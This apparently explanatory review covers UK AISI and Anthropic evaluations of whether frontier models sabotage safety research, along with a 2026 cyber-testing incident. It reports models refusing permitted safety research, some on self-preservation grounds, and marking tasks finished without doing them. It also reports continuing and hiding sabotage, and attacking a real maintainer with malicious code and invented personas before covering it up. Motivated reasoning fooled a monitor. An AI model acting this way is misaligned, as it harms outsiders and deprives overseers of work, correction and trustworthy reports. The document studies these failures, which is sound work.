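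Newer models appear to be better at spotting simulations even when the task is ordinary. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers recreated 50 real Claude Code tasks and asked models to compare each copy with the original. They tried Dish and a method that repeatedly revises the evaluator's moves to make them more realistic. Even with the better of the two, the copy passed as real less than 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This test was probably harder than AISI's, because each pair involved exactly the same task, and it did not use AISI's scaffold. Even so, AISI's scaffold may no longer pass for real use with 2026 models.

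## What the alignment tests found and how far the results can be trusted

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case of research sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The grader model flagged a small share of runs, and in most of these the target had done something less than ideal but had given a reasonable justification. The team's best guess is that the targets occasionally misunderstood the scenario, though it could not completely rule out sabotage.

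It isn't clear how many of the flagged runs people read. Souly and colleagues say in the main text that human review found them all to be false positives, but they say in a chart caption that reviewers read only a subset.

Sabotage that the grader missed is a bigger concern. The team could have estimated how much the grader misses by telling a model to sabotage some tasks and counting how many the grader flagged, but the case study doesn't describe such a check.

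### Open refusals

Refusals were much more common than suspected sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often declined to help, Opus 4.1 did much less often, and GPT-5 rarely or never did.

The models objected for three main reasons. Some disagreed with the aim of the research, arguing for example that self-preservation is sometimes legitimate or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. Models asked to help train themselves objected to doing so without human approval and oversight. Models also objected to tasks with broad effects, such as changes to training data or to models already in use, and sometimes offered recommendations instead of doing the work.

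The aim of the research had the largest effect on refusals. Both models refused safety-relevant tasks far more often than general ones, while removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate. This is odd, because the models had cited their own training as a reason to refuse. They may have found another objection when that one no longer applied. If so, a model's stated reason may not be what caused its refusal.

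The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused less often when it could reason before answering. It sometimes considered refusing, decided it was overthinking the wider implications, and then did the task. Reasoning had no significant effect on how often Sonnet 4.5 refused.

When the two models worked alone, they often skipped the task and called the tool that reports it as finished. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it.

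Models also refused to help with AISI's own research in two cases. When a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format the scenario descriptions for the case study, it declined to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. Another refusal came up when a researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models about their situation, but complied after the researcher wrote questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with the explanation.

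Whether these refusals are a fault depends on the reason for them. An open refusal is much safer than sabotage, because the researcher knows the work hasn't been done and can find another way. Wanting a human to approve changes to a model's own training also seems like proper caution, especially since the target couldn't check whether anyone had approved them.

The objection to the aim of the research is harder to defend. A model that refuses to help reduce self-preservation on the grounds that self-preservation is valuable is putting its own view of how models should behave ahead of its developer's, on a subject where developers especially need to be able to correct it. Refusing to format some text was plainly overcautious.

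Refusals also make the sabotage result less informative. A target that openly refuses a task cannot secretly sabotage it on that branch, so the evidence comes from branches where the target agreed to work. For Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot, those branches may have involved the tasks they objected to least.

### Mentions of being tested

Unprompted mentions of a possible test appeared in 12.7% of cases for the Opus 4.5 snapshot without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. Opus 4.1 generally had lower rates than both. In the sabotage scenarios, AISI's scaffold produced fewer of these mentions than the original Petri for every model tested.

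These figures count any mention, even a tentative one, including a suspicion that the user was trying to trick the model into doing something harmful. The models often went on to treat the situation as real, so suspicion may have affected their behaviour in a smaller share of cases.

The Opus 4.5 snapshot was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use when asked, so its lower rate may mean only that it mentioned the possibility of a test less often.

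GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is very weak evidence that it didn't notice one, because AISI could not see its reasoning and the model wrote little other text when calling tools.

### What finding no sabotage can show

Souly and colleagues acknowledge four limitations. A model might sabotage research only when highly confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger the team didn't test. The scenarios cover only some kinds of research. Evaluation awareness may have affected the results, and future models will probably recognise such tests more easily. Finally, the team tested only one route to harm and left out others, such as sabotaging ordinary code or decisions.

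To catch selective sabotage, Souly and colleagues suggest trying much harder to provoke misbehaviour while keeping the scenarios realistic.

The range of scenarios was also narrow, and a model's good record in one set of scenarios can't be assumed to carry over to another. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data. Robert Kirk worked on both that paper and AISI's case study.

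Even without these problems, the number of runs would limit what we can conclude from finding no sabotage. Suppose a model sabotages none of 297 independent runs, the number of scenarios in AISI's later version of the test. If its true sabotage rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^297, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. At that rate, a model would sabotage about 100 of every 10,000 tasks, which could do a lot of damage inside an AI company.

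The 1% figure also assumes that the grader catches all sabotage. If it caught only half, the bound would be about 2%. The scenarios share the same few motivations and activities, so they are not fully independent, which raises the bound further. The bound would also apply only to similar tasks, and only if the model behaves the same way whether or not a task looks like a test.

### The April 2026 follow-up

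In April 2026, AISI published a larger version of the test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. Merizian was not an author. The researchers tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They ran the models inside Claude Code itself, on 297 scenarios in which the model had to complete a whole task alone.

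They again found no unprompted sabotage. Refusals almost disappeared in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which UK AISI describes as an improvement in its blog post of the same title. This also removes one weakness of the earlier result, because the two models attempted nearly all the tasks and so had more chances to sabotage them. However, all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. Kirk and colleagues don't count this as sabotage, although a cautious saboteur might also leave work incomplete.

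The follow-up added a test of what a model does when sabotage has already begun. A separate model generated trajectories in which an AI system was undermining a research task. The researchers cut these off at various points and gave them to the model being tested as if they were its own earlier work. That model could then point out and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. Among cases where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as benign 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

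This is less direct evidence than the unprompted test, because a model that never starts sabotage might never be in this position, though it could be if it took over a job from another model. The test also shows that Mythos Preview would sometimes conceal sabotage, which the unprompted scenarios did not show.

The 0% for Opus 4.7 is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the model suggested notably often that it might be being tested, and all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. But the models rarely recognised that someone else had written the earlier part of the trajectory, so using prewritten text probably didn't distort the results much.

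### The July 2026 incident

Much stronger evidence of misbehaviour came from a capture-the-flag exercise that AISI was running in July 2026 to measure cyber capability, not alignment. AISI had given the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did at the time.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

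In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The test conditions partly explain the models' behavior. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its scope. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

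The incident doesn't contradict the results on research sabotage, because sabotage means secretly doing a task badly and Mythos 5 was trying too hard to complete one. But it shows that a good result on one alignment test is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Did Mythos 5 think its targets were simulated?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would look more like an honest mistake than a failure of alignment. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of this question, again without Merizian. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident using simulated tools with no internet access.

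The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They made up to 16 such edits, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

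After about four edits, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run, despite evidence that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers also added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, it went ahead in only three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

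Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often pointed out that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

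To see whether the behaviour was more widespread, they tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
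| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs.

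The low rates for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret. These models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved better because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test.

The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation based on separate incidents during its own cyber evaluations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's test. But in both simulations Mythos 5 took harmful actions far more often than these newer models, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

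### Why saying "this is a simulation" is a weak excuse

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding bad behaviour when a model says that nothing around it is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that a real person was not real and attacked that person. They also report that OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. If testers discarded every run that contained such a statement, they would discard the behaviour that caused the July incident.

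Such runs are still weaker evidence than an attack on a real target. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, although the attacks were outside the scope of its task either way. When a model has recognised a test, testers should be more sceptical of good behaviour than of bad, because a model that thinks someone is watching has an obvious reason to behave well and much less reason to behave badly.

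Motivated reasoning also makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the record of an earlier attack by Mythos 5. The monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning was persuasive. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it attributed its own incidents largely to Claude believing that the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

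This makes the flagged runs in the 2025 case study slightly more worrying. Reviewers dismissed them mainly because the targets gave reasonable justifications for their choices. The reviewers may well have been right, but a plausible justification is weaker evidence of honest work than it seemed at the time.
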